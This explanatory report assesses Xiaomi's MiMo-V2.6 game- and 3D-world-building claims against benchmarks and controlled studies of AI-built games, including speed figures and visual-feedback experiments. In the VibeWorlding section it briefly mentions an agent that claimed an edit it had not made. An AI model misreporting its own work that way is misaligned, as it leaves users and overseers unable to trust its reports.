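AA-3D, a new test listed in Artificial Analysis' *AI Model Evaluations*, is an even closer match to Vibe World. An agent receives a written brief and builds an interactive scene in three.js, the library that Xiaomi requested for its truck football game. People then vote between pairs of scenes without knowing who made them. The agent works offline and can't download ready-made 3D assets, so a good result would be some evidence of the model's own sense of space. It would be weaker evidence that the model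 can build games, because an interactive scene needn't have a goal or a way to lose. The test also doesn't cover building from a photograph or video. No AA-3D rating for MiMo-V2.6 turned up either, though Artificial Analysis may have published one.

Arena, the successor to LMArena, has tested the model on several leaderboards. Its *Leaderboard Changelog* records that MiMo-V2.6-Pro joined the boards for web development on 21 September, vision on 28 September, turning images into web pages on 7 October and agents on 15 October, but it doesn't give the model's ranks. Results from the image-to-web-page board would help test Xiaomi's claim that a picture is enough to start from, at least for flat pages.

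The agent board would be relevant to refinement. One of its signals from real sessions, steerability, measures how well a model follows its user's wishes. Until 30 September, this signal counted only whether a model fixed a mistake after a user corrected it, so a model that made no mistakes got no credit. Arena now judges every turn it can, and gives more weight to corrections that a user has to repeat, such as a third request for a lower staircase.

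### How fast the model runs

Both speeds quoted for Pro, 134 and 51 tokens a second, come from Artificial Analysis. Franzen cited 134 on the evening of the release. The figure of 51, from the firm's page for the model, ranks 44th of the 114 large open-weight models. That page is undated, but it still uses version 4.3.2 of the index, so it probably comes from September or October. Neither source names the provider that Artificial Analysis measured.

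Both figures may be correct. Anyone can host an open-weight model, and two companies with different hardware will run it at different speeds. One company's speed also varies with the number of customers, and a new model may have had few in its first hours. Artificial Analysis normally repeats its speed measurements every six hours, according to a note in its *MiMo-V2.5-Proの知能、性能、料金の分析*, so a journalist and a later reader can easily see different numbers.

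For planning, 51 tokens a second is the better figure. V2.5-Pro, which has the same number of parameters, ran at 46. The claims about UltraSpeed also support this figure. 新智元 gives a normal speed of 500 tokens a second and a peak of 1,000. The article describes this as up to ten times the speed of Pro, while Franzen reports Xiaomi's figure of up to 20 times. The table shows the multiples for each measured speed of Pro.

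| Speed of Pro | UltraSpeed at 500 | UltraSpeed at 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 51 tokens a second | 9.7 times | 19.5 times |
| 134 tokens a second | 3.7 times | 7.5 times |

Both claims make sense if Pro runs at 51, with ten times as the normal multiple and 20 times as the peak, but neither does if Pro runs at 134. "Up to ten times" could also refer to the peak, which would put Pro at 100, but then Xiaomi's figure of 20 would be wrong. The UltraSpeed numbers come from the launch, and no outside measurement of them has turned up.

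Mehta's "few minutes" is harder to achieve at the slower speed. At 51 tokens a second, one agent can write about 1,500 lines of code in five minutes, compared with about 4,000 at 134 tokens a second.

The time per round matters most for refinement. Suppose that in each round the agents write 8,000 tokens in sequence to report and repair faults, and the harness takes a minute to run the game and take screenshots.

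| Output speed | Time for one round | Full rounds in half an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 51 tokens a second | 3 minutes 37 seconds | 8 |
| 134 tokens a second | 2 minutes | 15 |
| 500 tokens a second | 1 minute 16 seconds | 23 |

Eight rounds is enough to fix a courtyard with two or three faults. UltraSpeed writes nearly ten times as fast as Pro but completes fewer than three times as many rounds in the same time, because the game takes a minute to run with either model.

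### Games made by users

People outside Xiaomi have had plenty of chances to build games with MiMo-V2.6 in MiMo Desktop, WorkBuddy or another harness. The press coverage doesn't document a game by a named user that others can play or inspect, though such games may exist.

One such game would be useful if its maker published the prompt, the harness and the code. It would show that the model can produce a playable game outside Xiaomi's own demonstration, and other people could look for the stuck gates. But even a large collection of such games would not show how often the model succeeds.

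Suppose 1,000 people each try to make a game, and 30 of them get a good one. Half of those 30 post it, while only 2% of the other 970 post their failures. The public would see about 15 good games and 19 bad ones, so the success rate would appear to be 44% when it is actually 3%. The bias can also run the other way, because a truck falling through the ground may attract more viewers than one scoring a goal.

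Design Arena avoids much of this problem. Its users commit to a prompt before they see any results, and the site collects votes on poor games as well as good ones. It still leaves out people who would never ask for a game on such a site, and a prompt typed out of curiosity is probably simpler than one from someone with a particular game in mind.

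## What controlled studies show about AI-built games and 3D worlds

Xiaomi's demonstration has no comparison group. Measuring what the screenshots, extra agents and extra rounds contributed would require building the same city with and without each. Researchers ran experiments of this kind on other systems in 2025 and 2026, as well as benchmarks that measure how often agents produce a working game. None of the five main studies below tested MiMo-V2.6, though one tested its predecessor.

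### VibeWorlding: furnishing a world from a library

In VibeWorlding, published in August 2026, an agent builds or alters a 3D world by placing objects from a fixed library. Ning and colleagues gave the agent tools for fetching and arranging objects but none for writing rules, so the study is relevant only to the scene-building part of Vibe World.

The benchmark starts from 323 worlds that artists built, each with 8 to 258 objects. A language model wrote 6,828 requests based on these worlds. A fifth of the requests are for a new world on an empty map, ranging from a bare theme ("an eerie wasteland shrine") to a full plan. The rest are for changes to an existing world. A few requests include something impossible, such as an object the library lacks, to test whether the agent points out the problem. The published results cover 254 test requests, 208 of them for changes.

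Some requests have a single right answer, such as moving a rock seven metres forward. For these, the score is the share of objects that the agent changed correctly. An open-ended request must pass six checks. A program first checks that no objects overlap and that none float. If the world passes both checks, Gemini 3.5 Flash judges whether the objects suit each other and whether the agent understood the request, carried it out correctly, and fetched suitable objects. Failing any check makes the score zero, so an agent with an independent 90% chance of passing each one would succeed on only 53% of open-ended requests (0.9⁶).

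Ning and colleagues used the same score as the reward when they trained their own models. Like Xiaomi, they used GRPO, but with 8 attempts per request instead of 16. The table also gives the pass rates from art annotators, who didn't know which model had made each world.

| Model | Weights | Automatic score | Passed by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| VibeWorlder-30B-A3B (trained by the team) | Open | 59.3% | 47.2% |
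| GPT-5.5 | Closed | 57.3% | 33.3% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | Closed | 56.9% | 46.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | Closed | 47.4% | 43.3% |
| Kimi K3 | Open | 44.5% | 26.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Closed | 42.7% | 13.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Closed | 24.3% | 13.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B (VibeWorlder before training) | Open | 13.6% | 13.3% |

A fairly small open model rose from near the bottom of the ranking to the top. Its lead over GPT-5.5 is only about five requests out of 254, which could easily be chance, and it had trained against the same judge that scored the test. But people rated it about level with Qwen3.8-Max, so the improvement is real even if first place is uncertain. The human percentages appear to be based on about 30 worlds per model, which would give a margin of error of up to 18 points either way. They are lower partly because people failed an agent that claimed an edit it hadn't made.

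Overlapping objects remained the most common weakness. Even after training, the models passed the check for overlaps only 59–68% of the time. In one failure, the agent moved a rock exactly seven metres but in the opposite direction, which left it 14 metres from its target. In another, it added a tree beside a chest as requested but also deleted a large tree that was already there.

Training worked better on requests with a known right answer. One of the team's smaller models raised its average reward from 0.14 to 0.64 on those requests, and from 0.04 to 0.37 on open-ended ones, with less steady progress. The two kinds of request also differ in difficulty, though, and only those with a known answer give partial credit. Xiaomi graded copies of pictures mostly with similarity measures and open-ended designs with a model's comparisons, so MiMo may likewise have learned to copy a scene more reliably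 than to invent one.

### Building games in code and in engines

Game benchmarks became much more demanding in little over a year. In September 2025, *V-GameGym* tested 70 models on 2,219 samples of small games for Pygame, a Python library. The top models succeeded on only 45%.

*GameDevBench* (Chi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 333 tasks in Godot, an open-source game engine. The tasks are adapted from online tutorials and include adding a walking animation or a minimap to an existing project. The average reference solution changes 114 lines across about five files. Gemini 3 Pro scored highest of the eight models, at 53.8%. The others included GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi K2.5. On average, the models did better on gameplay logic (51.4%) than on 3D graphics (38.4%) or 2D graphics (33.0%). Many of the graphics tasks require an agent to pick the right picture from a sheet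 of similar ones.

In June 2026, Luo and colleagues asked for complete games. Seven combinations of model and harness each built 140 two-dimensional games in Godot, from platformers to visual novels. The score is:

Score = BUILD × (0.15M + 0.35D + 0.15V + 0.35A)

BUILD is 1 if the game runs and the agent has supplied a usable recording of play, and 0 otherwise. M stands for mechanics, D for depth of content, V for functional visuals, such as readable warnings, and A for art. MiMo-V2.5-Pro, running in Claude Code, scored 32.33 on M, 22.59 on D, 27.45 on V and 20.65 on A, for a total of 24.10. Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest total at the time, 41.46. The survey *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) later listed a model called Seele02-pro at 50.70.

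*3D GameDev Arena* (Bai, Jian and colleagues, 2026), published in November, is the most recent of the five studies and the closest to Vibe World. In it, agents built 108 browser games from empty folders. Each task is a piece of a commercial game, such as a single boss fight inspired by *Monster Hunter*. The agents received a specification of 2,500 to 5,100 words and reference pictures of the interface, and had to find or generate any 3D models themselves. The median build took between 2.6 and 7.9 hours, depending on the AI model. The scores below are out of 100. The last is an AI model's expected share of wins when people choose between its game and an average rival's.

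| Model | Code tests | 3D presentation | Playability | Player preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 64.7 | 57.8 | 68.4 | 69.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 59.4 | 58.5 | 69.5 | 69.2 |
| Kimi K3 | 59.8 | 42.3 | 64.9 | 25.9 |
| GLM-5.3 | 51.2 | 23.5 | 54.9 | 35.8 |

Kimi K3 and GPT-6 Astra are nearly tied on the code tests, but players strongly preferred Astra's games. Using more 3D objects didn't help Kimi K3, which averaged 13 downloaded models and 60 simple shapes per game, while Astra used 17 simple shapes and almost no downloads. Bai and colleagues suggest that downloaded models come with their own scale and orientation, which the agent has to match to everything else. If they are right, simple geometry was a sensible choice for Xiaomi's sand-coloured city, as well as an easy one.

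Fixing a game seems to be easier for AI models than building one. *SWE-Game* (2026) tested six models on 247 tasks. Claude Opus 5 scored 83.46 for fixing bugs and 50.38 for building a game from a short brief. The scoring differs between the two kinds of task, so these scores are only roughly comparable.

### Deciding whether a game works

Each of these studies had to define a working game, and their methods would treat the courtyard's stuck gate differently.

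Chi and colleagues run tests inside Godot. A test can check whether two objects have touched or whether something is in view of the camera, and it gives the same result every time. Such tests are practical because the agents edit existing projects, so whoever writes a test knows much of the structure in advance. An agent starting from an empty folder chooses its own names, and a test that looks for `hasKey` would fail a working game that used a different name.

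Bai and colleagues deal with this by fixing the requirements before anyone sees the games, then writing separate tests for each finished game. Testers may read the game's internal state but not change its rules. They must reach each situation through the game's own operations, so they couldn't open the gate by setting `has_key` to true.

Many games can also be broken even when most individual checks pass. In *GameASG-Bench* (2026), which covers 47 browser games, the highest share of checks passed was 93.2%, but the highest rate of strict success was 55.3%. If a game must pass ten independent checks and has a 93.2% chance of passing each one, it will pass all ten about half the time.

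Luo and colleagues evaluate games through recorded play. The agent submits a list of timed key presses and mouse movements, the software replays them in the game, and GPT-5.5 scores two frames per second against a hidden list of requirements. The evaluator doesn't have to work out how to play an unfamiliar game, but the agent chooses what to show. Five of MiMo-V2.5-Pro's games ran but scored zero because the agent submitted no recordings. On a small sample, GPT-5.5 gave slightly higher scores than people did, averaging 26.0 against 22.7.

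In *GUI Agents for Continual Game Generation*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) used an agent to play 200 browser games by clicking and pressing keys, and to decide whether each game met each of its requirements. The agent agreed with human judges on 87.9% of the 1,548 requirements, while two humans agreed with each other on 91.4%.

Such agents still struggle with fast games. In a separate trial, the best agent cleared 66% of platformer levels within ten attempts, compared with 87% for people. Huang and colleagues left action games out of that trial because the agent's thinking time would have affected the results. An agent would probably have the same trouble testing a trap-filled palace in the style of Prince of Persia.

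People are the best judges of whether a game is enjoyable. In Bai and colleagues' public arena, participants play two games built from the same specification and vote without knowing which model made which. Kimi K3 scored above GLM-5.3 on the automatic measures, but players ranked GLM-5.3 higher, possibly because the automatic judge was given short silent clips while players had a whole session.

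| Study | Sample | How it decides | Best result | MiMo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chi and colleagues, February 2026 | 333 changes to Godot projects | Tests inside the engine | 53.8% | Not tested |
| Huang and colleagues, May 2026 | 200 browser games | An agent plays | 72.3% | Not tested |
| Luo and colleagues, June 2026 | 140 games in 2D | A model judges replayed inputs | 41.46 | V2.5-Pro, 24.10 |
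| Ning and colleagues, August 2026 | 254 requests for 3D worlds | Geometry checks and a model's judgement | 59.3% | Not tested |
| Bai and colleagues, November 2026 | 108 browser games | Code tests, an agent and people | 64.7 on code tests | Not tested |

The percentages aren't comparable between rows. Passing a test for one animation and satisfying a player for half an hour are very different achievements.

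### How much it helps to see the game

Chi and colleagues ran the clearest experiment on visual feedback. They gave each model the same tasks with and without two additions: a tool for taking screenshots of the Godot editor and instructions for recording video of the running game. Agents without these could still run Godot.

| Model | Without | With both | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 41.1% | 52.0% | +10.9 |
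| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 28.8% | 34.8% | +6.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 50.1% | 53.8% | +3.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.8% | 16.5% | +2.7 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 36.9% | 39.0% | +2.1 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 18.9% | 20.7% | +1.8 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 5.4% | 5.1% | −0.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 45.4% | 44.1% | −1.3 |

The average gain is 3.2 points. The survey gives a margin of 5.4 points either way for Gemini 3 Pro's result, so most of these changes are too small to mean much individually, but GPT-5.4's is probably not due to chance. Chi and colleagues also tested Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4 Mini and Gemini 3 Flash with video alone, and all three did better than with both additions together. GPT-5.4 Mini reached 43.2% with video alone. This would make sense if many faults appear only during play, because an editor screenshot doesn't show movement or the view from the player's camera.

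Visual feedback also made GPT-5.4 up to 3.3 times as expensive to run. It solved about a quarter more tasks, so each solved task cost roughly 2.6 times as much. The experiment shows that visual feedback can help, but not that it helps more than spending the same money on a second attempt.

The benefit of seeing the screen also depends on the type of fault. In *Coding with Eyes* (2026), which studied programs with windows and buttons, pictures helped more with faults of appearance than with faults of logic. The same would apply to the courtyard's staircase and gate. Letting the agents see the screen while they looked for bugs raised the share of tasks solved from 24.79% to 27.64%. Also giving the repair stage screenshots of the bugs raised it only to 28.29%.

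Measurements can help an agent that already has pictures. In *Inhabitant* (2026), an agent running on Claude Opus 5.5 controls a human figure in 3D scenes. It completed 85% of tasks with pictures alone and 95% when it also received measurements of the body and the scene. The difference was only two tasks, but without the measurements the agent also needed about 50% more tries and caused roughly twice as many collisions. When it had to decide for itself whether it had finished, it succeeded on 70% of tasks with pictures alone and 85% with measurements. A harness that reported the height of the staircase's lowest step would give this kind of help.

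Bai and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion, that testing the running game is what makes players prefer it. But they compare agents that differ in many other ways, and they count commands that build and test the whole project as live testing. Players preferred the games made by the two GPT models, yet browser tests alone made up 8% and 11% of those models' debugging commands, compared with 17% for Kimi K3 and 21% for GLM-5.3. Running the complete game may well matter, but these figures don't show that opening it in a browser more often makes players like it more.

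### One agent or several

A team of agents usually uses more tokens than a single agent, so a fair test has to give both the same number. None of the experiments here does this while keeping everything else the same, so they don't show whether a team does better than a single agent.

Play2Code, a system by Huang and colleagues, adds a second agent that plays each version of a game and sends the programming agent a list of repairs. Averaged over GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi K2.5, it met 66.8% of requirements. OpenGame, an existing system that runs and inspects its games but doesn't play them, met 52.2%, and a single reply from the model met 29.7%. Play2Code also has a memory that carries lessons from one game to the next, and Huang and colleagues found both the player and the memory essential. The comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of a second agent, because a single agent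 could also stop programming and play its own game. The gain may therefore come from the playing rather than from having a second agent.

*VibeGame* (2026) reports a larger gap. On part of Luo and colleagues' benchmark, adapted for browser games, its team of agents scored 55.65 and OpenGame scored 40.29, both using GPT-5.6 Luna. But VibeGame also has its own game engine, so the gap can't be attributed entirely to the team of agents.

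*Playfulness as Feedback for Agentic Game Development* (2026) compares its method with Play2Code at the same total token budget. Its method scored 60.05 on Luo and colleagues' benchmark, and Play2Code scored 52.46. How a system uses its tokens can therefore change its score by more than seven points. The comparison is weaker evidence about the effect of the number of agents, because Play2Code already has two.

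A more elaborate harness can also make a strong model's results worse. Ning and colleagues put GPT-5.5 into three published frameworks for building 3D scenes, each with its own routine for planning and self-correction. It scored between 13.6% and 16.3%, compared with 57.3% in the plain loop. The gap was smaller when people judged the results (11–23% against 33%), and the team had rebuilt the frameworks around its own tools, which may have put the frameworks at a disadvantage.

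### How long further rounds keep helping

In Play2Code, average scores rose in each of the first three rounds. The early rounds mostly exposed basic faults, such as controls that did nothing, and later ones dealt with finer points such as visual effects. Huang and colleagues then followed the games over five rounds. Some levelled off early and gained no more than ten points in total, while others improved throughout. The researchers grouped the games by the size of their gains afterwards, so the groups can't be used to predict which games are worth more rounds.

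Whether progress levels off can also depend on the measure. The *Playfulness* study scored its games after an initial build, after refinement and after a further cycle of development:

| Stage | Luo and colleagues' benchmark | Strict success on GameASG-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Initial build | 50.81 | 35.7% |
| After refinement | 54.45 | 57.4% |
| After a further cycle | 60.05 | 57.4% |

The further cycle didn't increase the number of games that passed the functional checks, but it raised a score weighted 70% towards content and art. Twelve people also preferred the final versions, though they rated clips and didn't play the games. In the last column, the initial build's 35.7% may cover fewer than 47 games, because 15 out of 42 gives that percentage and no whole number out of 47 does.

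Builds that use more tool calls aren't reliably better. For MiMo-V2.5-Pro, Luo and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.016) between the number of tool calls and the score. In Bai and colleagues' study, builds that became playable used 20–30% fewer tool calls than those that stalled. Hard tasks probably need more calls and fail more often, so cutting an agent off sooner wouldn't necessarily improve its games.

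The agents in these long builds rarely forgot what they were making. Bai and colleagues sampled actions from three of the models and found that 96–100% still served the task. The greater danger is damaging one thing while repairing another, as with the deleted tree. The researchers found that this is more likely in large code files, because an agent loses track of what different parts share. An average that rises every round can hide such damage, since a round that repairs three things and breaks one can still raise the average.

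The same trade-off can appear in training. *Catalyzing Interactive HTML Generation Capabilities via High-Fidelity Reinforcement Learning* (2026) added a reward for pages and small games that worked when an agent used them. The function score for games rose from 56.1 to 60.5, but the appearance score fell from 81.5 to 71.3. Comparing the results with reference screenshots restored the appearance and kept the gains in function. A reviewer in Vibe World could guard against the same problem by comparing each new screenshot with the previous round's.

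### Applying the findings to Xiaomi's system

The most direct evidence about MiMo is V2.5-Pro's score of 24.10, which is out of date. V2.6 apparently has the same pretrained base, but its later training included games and 3D scenes, and it scores much higher on general tests. Xiaomi's technical report also shows that scores on MiMo Visual Coding, the company's own benchmark, rose steadily during training. V2.6-Pro would therefore probably beat 24.10, though by how much is a guess.

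V2.5-Pro tended to write a full set of files before testing anything and then spend a long time running commands. Shell commands made up 56.3% of its tool calls, while reading and editing code made up 16.5%. Kimi K2.6 inspected the rendered game about 21 times per task and scored 30.65. GPT-5.5 inspected it only about twice per task but scored 39.49, so frequent inspection alone doesn't explain a good score. These studies don't show whether V2.6 has kept V2.5-Pro's habits.

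The benefit of visual feedback to V2.6 is also hard to predict. The two open-weight models in Chi and colleagues' experiment, Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3.5, gained almost nothing from it. V2.6 is newer and had a good deal of training on visual tasks, so it may gain more. Its low price also makes the added cost of feedback matter less. At Xiaomi's prices, the tokens used in Bai and colleagues' builds would cost roughly $1.50 to $4.60 a game. But those builds took hours, so they are poor evidence of what a model can make in a few minutes.

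The studies provide the least evidence on Xiaomi's claim that a picture or video is enough to start from. Most of their tasks begin with text or an existing project. Bai and colleagues supply pictures of the interface along with thousands of words of instructions, and some *SWE-Game* tasks include reference videos. An agent given only a photograph of a courtyard has to invent much more.

The harness may affect results more than visual feedback does. Gemini 3 Flash solved 45.4% of Chi and colleagues' tasks in Google's own harness but 30.3% in the open-source OpenHands, probably because OpenHands' editing tools didn't suit the model. That 15-point difference is larger than any gain they measured from visual feedback. The harness used for Vibe World is still unknown.
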